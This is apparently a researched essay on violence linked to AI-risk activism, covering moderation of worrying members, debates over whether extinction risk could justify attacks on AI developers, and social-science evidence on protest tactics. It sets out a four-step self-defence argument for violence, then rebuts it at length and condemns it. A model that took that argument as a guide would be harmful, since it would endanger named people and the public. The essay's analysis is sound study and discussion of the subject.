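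People who considered violence and changed their minds could also help by explaining whether a friend in the movement talked them out of it or they lost interest for unrelated reasons. They have little incentive to come forward, so the successes PauseAI hopes for would mostly be invisible, but that is no reason to assume there are many.

### What a group can do about a worrying member

"It's time to actually act" sounds ominous after a firebombing, but in December it could just as easily have been a call to join a march. Campaigners write such things constantly, and a moderator has to decide how to respond without knowing whether the writer means protest or violence.

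A warning is the mildest response. It states the rule and keeps the person in contact with others, but he may also learn from it what not to say. Stop AI answered Moreno-Gama's question correctly and kept talk of violence off its forum, but its answer also ended the conversation. When someone asks in advance whether he may talk about violence, there is good reason to ask him privately why he wants to know. Asking takes a few minutes, and his reply may show whether he is curious, joking or in distress.

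Banning someone over violence protects other members from threats and from being drawn into a plan, but the group can no longer watch him, and he may have a new grievance. PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama only after the attack, when he was in custody and the ban could protect little except the group's reputation. Stop AI had faced a harder case with Kirchner, whom it expelled while he was still free and then lost track of. A group that bans someone over violence should therefore decide at the same time who else needs to know.

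It should also keep the messages. PauseAI's moderator began removing Moreno-Gama's posts, as was standard for any ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might want them. Routine deletion makes sense for spam, but after a threat it can destroy evidence that matters to both sides. The 34 messages might help prosecutors show intent, or help the defence show that he used to favour peaceful methods. Deletion also looks like a cover-up, and anyone who deletes records to obstruct an investigation risks prosecution. A ban should instead hide the posts from the public while the group stores a dated copy.

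The hardest decision is when to tell the police. Threat assessors call it "leakage" when someone reveals a planned attack to third parties. A moderator who learns of a named target, a date, a weapon or signs of preparation should go straight to the police, and the group should also warn the target. Stop AI did both in November 2025. A vague or despairing message calls for a milder response, such as a private conversation, a second moderator's opinion, a crisis line or a call to a relative. Reporting every such message would overwhelm the police with false alarms and teach frightened members to hide their worst thoughts.

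Waiting for certainty also has dangers. OpenAI had paid reviewers and far more resources than any protest group, but it still made a decision it regretted after its systems flagged a ChatGPT user who later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killing eight people. About a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to tell the police, but The Next Web reported that the company's leaders overruled them. Altman later apologised.

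Reporting Moreno-Gama in December would probably have achieved little. He had no criminal record, his known posts contained no explicit threat, and prosecutors describe weeks of planning, most or all of which would have come after December. A group can still improve its chances by writing down beforehand when it will report someone and who will decide. Otherwise the decision falls to whichever moderator is online, who may be a friend of the person concerned.

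### The Zizians

Reports about violence and AI safety often mention the Zizians, a small group that formed around a blogger known as Ziz and broke away from the rationalist community. Police and journalists have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead were a landlord in California, a couple in Pennsylvania, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's own associates. Prosecutors have charged people connected to the group over the deaths of the landlord and the agent.

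Fear of AI helps explain how some of the Zizians met, but very little about whom they allegedly killed. Ziz had moved to the Bay Area hoping to work on AI risk, and several members came from circles where people discussed it constantly. But the group also held intense beliefs about animal rights, and unusual ones about decision theory and the human mind. None of the people killed was an AI executive or researcher. The landlord had been in a dispute with tenants over rent, and the agent died in a shootout after a traffic stop.

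## The argument over whether extinction risk could justify violence

Critics of the AI safety movement often argue that its beliefs would justify violence if anyone took them seriously. If the people building AI are about to kill everyone, stopping them by force looks like self-defence. The movement's leaders reject this conclusion. Some say an attack could not prevent extinction, others say it would make extinction more likely, and others say it would be wrong whatever it achieved.

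### The self-defence argument

Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. People may use force, even deadly force, against someone who is about to kill the innocent.
2. AI developers are about to kill everyone, or are at least taking a serious risk of it. They don't mean to, but neither does a drunk driver.
3. Nothing milder will stop them in time.
4. Force against them is therefore permissible.

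Most people accept the first step, the movement supplies the second, and critics tend to take the third for granted. Ethical accounts of self-defence normally require force to be proportionate to the threat and necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would stop it. Many also require a reasonable chance of success, though philosophers disagree about this. When the threat is extinction, almost any harm can look proportionate, so the argument depends mainly on whether an attack is necessary and whether it would work.

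Most people who put this argument forward don't believe the second step and are describing what they think other people's beliefs imply. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* describes the reaction when a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. Some readers refused to believe that AI researchers thought this way, reasoning that anyone who did would be "bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter." Goedecke replied that many of them do believe it, and that people have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s. The writer Sarah Haider made the same inference in good faith. According to Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a debate he hosted in April 2026, she said she would call for violence, or at least condone it, if she thought doom was likely.

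LessWrong users debated the question in 2023, after a user sceptical of the community's worldview asked why violence against AI laboratories was taboo when it seemed to follow from that worldview. One participant said he had never heard anyone sincerely argue for such violence, only people saying that someone else's views implied it.

There are a few exceptions. The man accused of the April attack on Sam Altman's home allegedly carried a document that urged others to kill. One commenter on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that any act is legitimate if it really lowers the chance of extinction, but added that violence was not necessarily the right answer now. Other readers downvoted the comment.

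Critics conclude from the movement's restraint that its members don't mean what they say. Participants in the 2023 debate answered that many people believe a terrible wrong is being done and still don't attack anyone. Ethical vegans think factory farms torture billions of animals, and opponents of abortion think clinics kill children, but hardly any of them turn to violence. The user who had started the debate replied that none of those wrongs would end the human race. That difference raises the stakes but doesn't make an attack more likely to succeed.

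The other conclusion is that a belief with such ugly implications must be false. Yudkowsky mocked this as an appeal to consequences, since a danger can be physically possible even if somebody might use it to argue for violence.

### Whether an attack could prevent anything

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), published within days of the attack on Altman's home. He argues that unlawful violence can't save the world in this case, so nobody needs to ask whether it would be worth it.

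A ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, he writes, they could still produce the system that kills everyone else. Removing a person or a company doesn't help either, because others would take their place. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one developer, the rest would buy its chips.

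In other causes, partial success still helps. Preventing one coal-fired power station leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But Yudkowsky says that if someone shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only a little later. The extra time would be less than 5%, because research doesn't slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it. He compares violence to a parent killing puppies in the hope of curing a child's cancer, which won't work however desperate the parent is.

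One reader objected that an attacker would not recognise himself in this comparison, because the head of an AI company has some influence over AI, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. The reader thought a closer parallel would be a father who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from returning. The father has noticed a real connection but badly misjudged what he can do about it.

A more serious objection is that even a delay would be valuable. Another reader, commenting on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argued that closing Google's laboratory might give the world several more months to pass laws or make progress on alignment. The reader was defending local campaigns, not violence, but the argument applies to anything that slows AI down. A third commenter doubted that leading researchers are so easy to replace, since Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had spent heavily and failed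 to catch up.

These objections show that Yudkowsky overstates his case when he treats a delay as worthless. If the world might agree to a halt next year, an extra month is worth having. But the possible delay is short. One reader estimated that Chinese developers were a year or two behind the Americans, and by December 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. A participant in the 2023 debate estimated that even the loss of every large laboratory's staff would delay development by a year at most, because the computing power would still exist.

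An attack would also affect the chance of an agreement. Suppose the world has four years left and a 20% chance of agreeing to a halt in that time, spread evenly over the months. If an attack added one month, the total would rise to about 20.4%. But if the attack also made agreement 3% less likely in any given month, the total would be about 19.8%, below the original 20%. The futility argument is therefore not enough without the argument about backlash. Another reader made a similar point about tone, warning that "violence doesn't help at all" is less persuasive than saying it does worse than the alternatives, because anyone attracted to violence can think of some small way in which it might help.

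### Lawful force and private violence

Yudkowsky wants a law against superintelligence, and he accepts that every law ultimately relies on force. He argues that force used by a well-run government differs from what most people call violence because people can predict and avoid it. It comes from a short list of sources, such as a country, a state or a city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. People who pay their taxes, for example, know that nobody will shoot them over taxes. A private attacker follows rules that only he knows, and each new attacker makes life less predictable for everyone.

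The law he has in mind is an international treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt dangerous advances in AI but leave people free to use current, safe systems. Yudkowsky summarises his organisation's draft as requiring governments to gather the expensive chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

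Several readers thought Yudkowsky drew the line between state and private force in the wrong place. A German reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of his TIME essay, argued that police killings are violence too and that legal acts can be wrong. Her examples included Breonna Taylor, whom American police shot dead in her home. She still sympathised with Yudkowsky for being open about the force his treaty would need.

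A Russian reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had trouble seeing the distinction, and later realised that this came from living in Russia. The reader wrote that legislators there make laws so broad that everyone breaks them, so the state can punish anyone it chooses. State force of this kind is neither predictable nor avoidable. Yudkowsky limits his claim to high-functioning states, but a worldwide ban would have to operate in the others too. The reader thought the ban might still work in Russia if someone could convince Vladimir Putin that superintelligence would kill him.

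Another commenter used the English Civil War to argue that lawfulness is distinct from state authority. On this view, Parliament's war against Charles I was legitimate mainly because Parliament kept to norms that the king was breaking, and less because of its official standing. The example is a good one, and Yudkowsky has said that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery. But it doesn't support a lone attacker with a private list of targets, who can't claim, as Parliament could, to be enforcing anyone's rules. Parliament had published its grievances and represented people who could hold it to account.

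A further objection is that governments may never act. One reader asked what should happen then, given how much technology companies can spend on lobbying. Another answered that, on Yudkowsky's view, the result would be extinction, and that defeating the American and Chinese armed forces would be much harder than winning a vote. This answer is bleak but logically sound. If lawful methods fail, the third step of the self-defence argument becomes true, but an attack still has to work. The answer does less to reassure a frightened person, who hears only that nothing will help.

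### What the airstrike sentence proposed

Critics who say the movement has already called for violence nearly always cite one sentence from Yudkowsky's TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023). Near the end of his list of measures for a worldwide halt, he wrote that if intelligence shows a country outside the agreement is building a large computing cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach, and be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike.

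The sentence therefore describes governments enforcing an existing ban. It does not call for attacks by private individuals, or for a government to bomb a company that is breaking no rule. But it proposes an act of war against a country that never signed the ban, and Yudkowsky adds in the essay that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He later explained that he meant the risk of retaliation by the other side.

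Press coverage was harsher. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* exaggerated a willingness to risk nuclear war into a preference for it, though the essay does rank preventing extinction from AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange."

Yudkowsky says that opponents fabricated quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres. Neither phrase is in the essay. But a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that, on a podcast some weeks earlier, he had imagined a world in which the United States and China agreed to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He withdrew the remark soon afterwards and has consistently opposed the first use of nuclear weapons since. The quotation about nuking is still false, but people who remember him saying something similar have some basis for it.

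He is so explicit because he thinks a clear threat is less likely to have to be carried out. Governments have started wars because they misread how others would respond, and he cites Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea built an illegal data centre, he would want diplomats to tell it plainly that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building if it stayed open. The TIME essay left out these warnings, which may be one reason the sentence sounded so aggressive. He says the magazine gave him one day to write the essay.

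Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether the agreement could be enforced against countries that had not signed it. One wrote that attacking a state that never signed a treaty can't count as enforcing the treaty. Another compared the agreement to the Biological Weapons Convention, saying that a country that openly built biological weapons might expect a military response even if it had not signed. The comparison is loose, because that convention has no inspectors and refers complaints to the UN Security Council. Anyone who rejects Yudkowsky's proposal on these grounds is making a serious objection to it as dangerous foreign policy, which is different from accusing him of incitement.

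Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at about 50%, debated the sentence with John Alioto, an AI engineer. Alioto called it "violent rhetoric" because it names an airstrike, makes no exception for allies or civilians, and doesn't require a vote by the countries that signed. Shapira replied that every serious proposal for a law includes some provision for people who break it, and that critics had treated a minor detail as the main point. He conceded that it could be called excessively violent if only the United States and China signed and then bombed France or Russia for building a data centre.

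By the end, they disagreed about little except wording. Alioto said he would not have objected if Yudkowsky had asked for "sufficient enforcement", even if that included military action. He also said that the sentence called for violence but not for vigilante justice, and that Yudkowsky was not responsible for other people's crimes. Alioto's preferred wording would probably have caused less alarm, but it would also have hidden that the policy could involve military force from readers who needed to judge it.

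### Whether violence would set the cause back

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a post on LessWrong, argues that attacks would raise the risk of extinction. It lists about eighteen ways this might happen, many of them overlapping. Its main claim is that the movement does best by arguing and would lose a violent conflict, because governments and companies have police, intelligence services and armies.

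Politicians would cancel meetings with anyone connected to the cause. Laboratories would cite security as a reason to keep research secret, end outside audits and treat worried employees as possible threats. That would silence the people best placed to notice a danger. Executives who feared for their lives might hurry to finish their systems, and cautious researchers would avoid a field associated with terrorism. China, which does not tolerate violence by private groups, would probably refuse to deal with such a movement, and an international agreement needs China. The author adds that even someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 98% should want to avoid raising it to 99%.

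One claim in the 2023 debate was that anyone certain of doom should try anything with the slightest chance of success. But if doom were certain, no act could help. If it isn't, there is some small chance of survival, and one participant asked where that chance comes from. If most of it depends on international agreements and on companies starting to take the danger seriously, an attack puts that chance at risk, and the more pessimistic a person is, the more careful they should be to protect it.

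Commenters on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* questioned whether the whole movement would be blamed for violence. One wrote that any violence would probably come from a separate faction, and that sabotage by a few radical environmental groups has had little effect on mainstream climate campaigners. Another complained that this kind of post gets one-sided feedback, because people who favour terrorism are unlikely to reply and point out its mistakes. The author accepted the criticism. He had asked two AI models to look for errors, and one suggested setting out the best case for violence, but he left it out for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That was a sensible precaution, but it means he never tested his argument against the best opposing one.

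The author had predicted that a single violent act would probably brand the entire movement as extremist for good. The attack on Altman's home partly tested this. Some commentators did try to brand the movement that way, but PauseAI US still held its demonstration in Washington that month and met members of Congress, and in September tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign. So the prediction was too strong, at least for an attack that hurt nobody and that every group condemned at once. Nobody knows how the public would have reacted to a death, or how many officials quietly became harder to reach.

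Yudkowsky also cites, as evidence for a backlash, online taunts in which some supporters of faster AI development mock worried people for not being violent. He argues that they would not do this if they expected violence to hurt AI companies more than it hurt the safety movement. The advice not to be provoked is sound, but the taunts are weak evidence because people also post such things as jokes or to win an argument. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* pointed out that one of the posts it reproduced was a joke making the same point as the essay.

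### Whether it would be wrong even if it worked

The futility and backlash arguments are both about results, which raises the question of whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI. People asked Yudkowsky this after his essay appeared. He answered that he had not said it would be, and linked to his older essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

In that 2008 essay, he argues that people evolved to deceive themselves, often feeling sure that breaking the rules or seizing power would be for everyone's good when it would mainly benefit themselves. A person who reasons their way to killing someone for the greater good should therefore suspect the reasoning, however convincing it feels. He considers the familiar thought experiment in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. He says a mind without this weakness might be right to kill the one, but a human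 can never be in that situation because humans can't trust their own certainty.

Participants in the 2023 debate reached similar conclusions. One defended the taboo by arguing that people who think they have found an exception are almost always mistaken and usually do harm. Another compared it to a guardrail that nobody should remove without understanding why it is there, and cited environmentalists who made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power. The user who had started the debate asked when violence could ever be justified, if not to prevent extinction. A third participant conceded that it would count strongly in favour of a violent act if humanity would clearly die without it and the act would clearly have a good chance of saving humanity. But he thought such clarity was extremely unlikely, and that anyone who felt they had it was probably mistaken.

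A rule that lets people attack any group they sincerely believe is about to cause mass death also has to work when others apply it. One critic of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* wrote that everyone reading it would be dead within a century without AI, but might not be with AI. Someone who holds that view could see Yudkowsky's campaign as a threat to billions of lives, and the rule would then permit an attack on him. People disagree enormously about the risk from AI, so letting each of them act on their own estimate would make everyone less safe, including those who wanted the rule.

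This argument is stronger than the one from futility because it holds even if an attack achieves something. But it is still partly about results, and some readers wanted a simpler statement. Other people in AI safety said plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil, for the same reasons that murder usually is. They added that this would not persuade someone who was considering an attack, which is why Yudkowsky argues about consequences at such length.

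One commenter was uneasy with both approaches. The commenter worried that when ordinary people hear a long argument that terrorism would not work, they notice that the speaker did not simply say it was wrong, and wonder what else he might talk himself into. The commenter suggested that ordinary morality might matter most in an emergency, when people most need to be able to trust each other, but was not confident of having a full argument for this. The worry is reasonable, because a campaigner who says only that violence is ineffective implies that the public's safety depends on his calculation of whether it would work.

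### Whether warnings of extinction cause violence

Some critics argue instead that warnings of extinction push unstable people towards violence, whatever the speaker intends. After the April attack, RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) said that "AI doomers" in general had begun attacking technology companies, although police had arrested one man for the attack. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* made a more careful case. It compared the attack to the bombing campaign of Ted Kaczynski, who wanted to destroy modern technology before it led to disaster. It also reported that before the attack, the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had told podcast journalists that AI would probably end the human race.

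The interview is good evidence of what Moreno-Gama believed, but it doesn't establish the article's assumption that this belief caused the attack. He has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, and his lawyer blames acute psychosis. Both explanations could be true, since a person in a psychotic crisis may fixate on whatever frightens them most. In that case, a different fear might have led to a different target or to no attack.

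Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, has also criticised the doomers and says that companies need to explain the benefits of AI better. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* is skeptical of this, because in 2015 Altman himself said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world." Several heads of AI companies also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If such warnings are dangerous in themselves, the executives selling AI bear some of the responsibility.

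Critics sometimes call warnings about extinction from AI "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence more likely without anyone being able to predict who will commit it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have a duty to ask their followers to behave, and says that they already ask. But he argues that they can't succeed every time, because some people in any large population are mentally ill. If one person's possible reaction were reason enough to withhold a warning, nobody could discuss any serious danger. He thinks withholding warnings would be especially foolish with AI, since staying quiet about a real risk of extinction could lead to everyone's death.

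Doctors, climate scientists and opponents of nuclear weapons have all told the public frightening things, and few people think they should have kept quiet in case someone reacted violently. This is also a good defence of the AI safety movement's warnings, provided the danger is likely enough that people need to know about it, even if the movement isn't certain. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million will therefore see much less value in the warnings and be quicker to blame them for any harm.

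Even if a warning is true, not every way of expressing it is justified. Campaigners can say that AI might kill everyone without setting a date, calling executives murderers or telling a frightened crowd they will all die soon. They can also tell people what to do next, since someone who believes in the danger and sees no lawful way to respond is in the worst position. Alioto came close to this view. He did not hold speakers responsible for other people's crimes, but he told Shapira that someone who can trace a path from today's AI to the end of the world should also be able to foresee that violent language might be misread.

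If an unstable person can pick up a dangerous idea from public argument, the critics' claim that true believers would be bombing data centres is at least as risky as the warning of extinction. It implies to frightened people that restraint is hypocrisy and that violence would prove their sincerity. The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama contained similar reasoning.

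## What research on protest says about disruption and violence

Much of the argument over violence depended on guesses about how the public and politicians would react. Social scientists have studied these reactions in other movements by comparing historical campaigns, showing people news stories about protests, and checking how places voted after a demonstration. Most find that violence wins a movement less support than peaceful protest does. They disagree about the effects of blockades and other nonviolent disruption. Those effects matter more for AI safety, because its radical flank has mostly blocked doors.

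### Campaigns against governments

Activists who argue for nonviolence often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Orazani and colleagues (2021) note in *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* that where governments cracked down, nonviolent campaigns were six times as likely as violent ones to reach their goals. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to the number of participants. Far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and soldiers are less willing to fire on a crowd that may include their neighbours.

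Critics object that each campaign gets a single label, and that many labelled "nonviolent" included riots or attacks on police stations. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. Violent and nonviolent campaigns may also have faced different odds from the start. If rebels take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, violence will look less effective than it is. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones.

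These campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They often won when soldiers and officials stopped obeying orders, and nothing similar would produce a treaty on AI. The violent campaigns were mostly armed insurgencies, so their failure rate is weak evidence about what a lone man with a firebomb would achieve. Chenoweth's best-known rule of thumb, that governments hardly ever survive once 3.5% of the population joins a campaign against them, is also about toppling regimes. In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, and PauseAI's largest march drew about a thousand at most.

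### What people say after reading about a protest

Experiments come closer to the AI case. A researcher shows some people a news story about a peaceful protest, shows others a story about a violent one, and asks everyone how much they support the cause. Orazani and colleagues combined many such experiments in a meta-analysis. Nonviolent protest raised support by d = 0.25, while the effect of violent protest (d = -0.04) was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

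The letter d stands for the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Half of the comparison group scores above that group's median. If scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, an effect of 0.25 means that about 60% of the other group scores above the same median, which puts ten more people in every 100 on the supportive side. For violent protest, the share above the median is about 48%, with a margin of error from 42% to 55%.

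On this evidence, violence mostly loses the support that a peaceful protest would have won. The experiments don't establish that it leaves a cause worse off than no protest at all, though that is within the margin of error. They also can't measure how far a violent group might frighten people into silence or concessions, because volunteers filling in a questionnaire at home have no reason to be afraid.

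Orazani and colleagues defined violence as intentional physical harm, so they counted blocking roads and peacefully occupying buildings as nonviolent. Their estimate of 0.25 therefore combines petitions with blockades like Stop AI's at OpenAI and doesn't separate their effects.

People seem to object to violence mainly on moral grounds. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports an experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in autumn 2019. Respondents supported a movement much more when it used nonviolent rather than violent tactics, chiefly because they thought nonviolence was right in itself, and less because they expected it to work. This supports the reader of Yudkowsky's essay who worried about how the public hears a long argument that terrorism would be ineffective, since most listeners apparently want to hear that it is wrong.

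Researchers disagree more about disruption. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 and 511 participants, in which people judged disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less. The researchers found no evidence that this damaged the wider cause.

A much larger experiment did find such damage. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports on 8,001 French citizens assigned to a control condition or to one of four protests: a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme actions.

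The experiments may disagree because their sample sizes differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a two-group experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. An experiment with 511 people split evenly in two can reliably detect an effect of about 0.25 but will often miss a smaller one. The French experiment had about 1,600 people per condition, enough to detect an effect of 0.1. The smaller experiments are therefore weak evidence that disruption leaves a cause unharmed, and the French one deserves more weight.

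### Whether radicals help moderates

A blockade that makes its own participants unpopular could still help the movement if it made other campaigners look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", looked for this in donations to seven civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 (recounted in Waging Nonviolence, 2022). Moderate groups took in more money when radical action peaked. But donors may have been responding to the movement's victories or to the news in general, and donation records can't separate these causes.

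Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to isolate the effect with two experiments on 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied independently. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and offices, doused streets with animal blood and sometimes advocated violence. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

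People who had first read about radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more, and the second experiment, on the climate movement, had the same result. The gain works out to about d = 0.14 in both experiments, which by the earlier conversion means that about 56% of those who read about the radical tactics would score above the comparison group's median. They also saw the moderate group's tactics as less radical by contrast and identified with the group more.

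In Simpson and colleagues' first experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by about a point, roughly four times what the moderate group gained. They also found that extreme demands alone did not reliably raise support for the moderates. If that carries over to AI activism, Stop AI's call for a permanent ban would not reliably make PauseAI's call for a pause look sensible, though its blockades might.

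The French researchers looked for the same effect and did not find it, although their sample was probably large enough to detect it. Simpson and colleagues had warned that their own design might lead participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. People who hear about a road blockade in October and a petition in December may remember only that both were about the climate.

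One well-known test outside the laboratory, by Ostarek and colleagues (2024), used polls from just before and just after a wave of protest by Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads and interrupted sporting events to stop new oil and gas licences. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest*, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. Ostarek's team also linked the rise to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil, which makes coincidence less likely. But the whole country saw the protests, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison, and a UN climate summit was in the news at about the same time.

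The Climate Emergency Fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in this result. It has also funded Social Change Lab, the research group where Ostarek is director of research, as the lab disclosed in the Manifund funding bid *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. These ties don't make the poll numbers wrong, and the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability*. But a 3.3-point rise in one country after one campaign is weak evidence for a theory that activists often treat as settled.

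### What Just Stop Oil got for its publicity

Just Stop Oil campaigned for three years and stopped in March 2025, saying it had won its demand. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines the group's press coverage and a series of opinion polls. The group was very good at getting attention. In April 2023, a few of its disruptive actions received more coverage than an Extinction Rebellion march at least a hundred times larger than Just Stop Oil's biggest protest.

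Most of that coverage was about the disruption. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned Just Stop Oil also mentioned oil and gas licences. In the *Guardian*, a relatively sympathetic newspaper, 19 of 27 articles stated the group's demand clearly in April 2022, but only 2 of 34 did in June 2023. When the researchers surveyed 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 of the 250 could say roughly what it wanted.

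Berglund and colleagues found no sign that the group changed public opinion about climate change in either direction. Opinion on new licences moved against the group's demand in the summer of 2023 and later moved back. Conservative voters accounted for most of the shift, which the researchers attribute to the Conservative government's defence of new licences at the time. The group did help make licences an issue on which both main parties took a position, but nobody can say whether Labour would have promised to end new licences without the group.

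Supporters of harsher laws also used the protesters to make their case. In a 2023 survey, respondents answered questions about punishment before any mention of Just Stop Oil, and only 29% favoured prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest. In a later poll, a majority approved of the long sentences that Just Stop Oil members had received. AI campaigners who copy these tactics are likely to face some of the same treatment.

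A trial with real news stories had slightly more favourable results. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, by Vandeweerdt and a co-author, sampled 100 British articles about disruptive environmental protests, with widely read ones more likely to be chosen. It compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none. Readers were more likely to name the environment as a top national problem. Their support for three environmental policies rose by 3%, from a baseline of 47%, but the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. The results are preliminary, and nobody knows whether such small changes add up over many articles or fade within a day.

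### Rain and the ballot box

None of this shows whether protests change what people do. Comparing places with and without protests can't settle the question, because people protest most where a cause is already popular. Economists get around this problem by using rain, which keeps people at home. If two counties are otherwise alike and it unexpectedly rains in one on the day of a protest, the difference in later votes is probably due to the protest. As a check, researchers repeat the calculation for days without a protest, when rain shouldn't predict later votes.

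Madestam and colleagues' study of the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 holds up well. Rain on that day lowered the Republican share of the vote by about one point in the elections that followed. They repeated the test for 627 other dates, and hardly any produced an effect as large. They estimate that each additional protester brought in more than twelve Republican votes, probably because bigger rallies come with more organising and news coverage. Democratic votes as a share of the population did not rise where it rained, so the rallies seem to have brought out supporters more than they converted opponents.

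Hungerman and Moorthy studied the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. Rain that day predicted weaker support for environmental spending years later and more birth defects, which pollution can cause, in the 1980s. Rain on other days predicted neither. But of the five pollutants they checked, only carbon monoxide showed a clear difference.

Other studies of this kind are less reliable. Larreboure and González found that the 2017 Women's March raised the vote for female candidates, but rain did not predict attendance, so they used a statistical procedure to choose other weather measures. Klein Teeselink and Melios found that the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests moved votes to the Democrats. However, they ran nine checks on periods when no such effect should appear, and six came out positive, so something other than the protests may explain their result.

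Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the 1960s is the main one to cover violence. Commons Library's *Protest movements* reports that states with nonviolent protest tended to vote more Democratic, while states with more violent protest tended to vote more Republican. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of only the violent protests, so his evidence that they backfired is stronger than his evidence that peaceful protests helped. Pooling the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results gives an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding Wasow's violent protests lowers the average to about 1.1 points, and the true figure could be zero, so these studies support only peaceful protest.

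### From attention to policy

In *When Are Social Protests Effective?*, Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues suggest that researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. They sort studies by type of protest, audience and outcome. Peaceful, lawful protest works best for getting sympathetic people to join in. Disruptive protest, and occasionally even violent protest, can be better at getting people who resist a cause to accept a policy change. These people may dislike the protesters but still want to concede something to stop the trouble.

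This pattern fits Vandeweerdt's trial, where readers identified less with environmentalists but supported their policies slightly more. In the French experiment, however, support for policies fell too. Shuman and colleagues call the pattern first evidence, and they based it on reading and classifying studies rather than statistically pooling the results.

If these studies are right, the pattern they found favours lawful protest for AI safety at present. Large majorities in the United States already want AI companies to meet safety standards, even if that slows development. Many of these sympathisers do nothing, and peaceful protest is the better way to mobilise them. The people who still resist are mostly company executives and some officials, and almost none of the studies measured their reactions.

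Public support also doesn't turn into law by itself. A review by the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion played a significant part in 75% of cases of policy change, according to *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*. That figure covers only cases where policy changed, so it leaves out popular demands that failed. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 US policy questions and found that average citizens' wishes had almost no independent effect once they accounted for wealthy people and organised interests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay on LessWrong by a technology founder, argues that this describes politics when few voters are watching, and that money has much less influence once an issue can decide elections.

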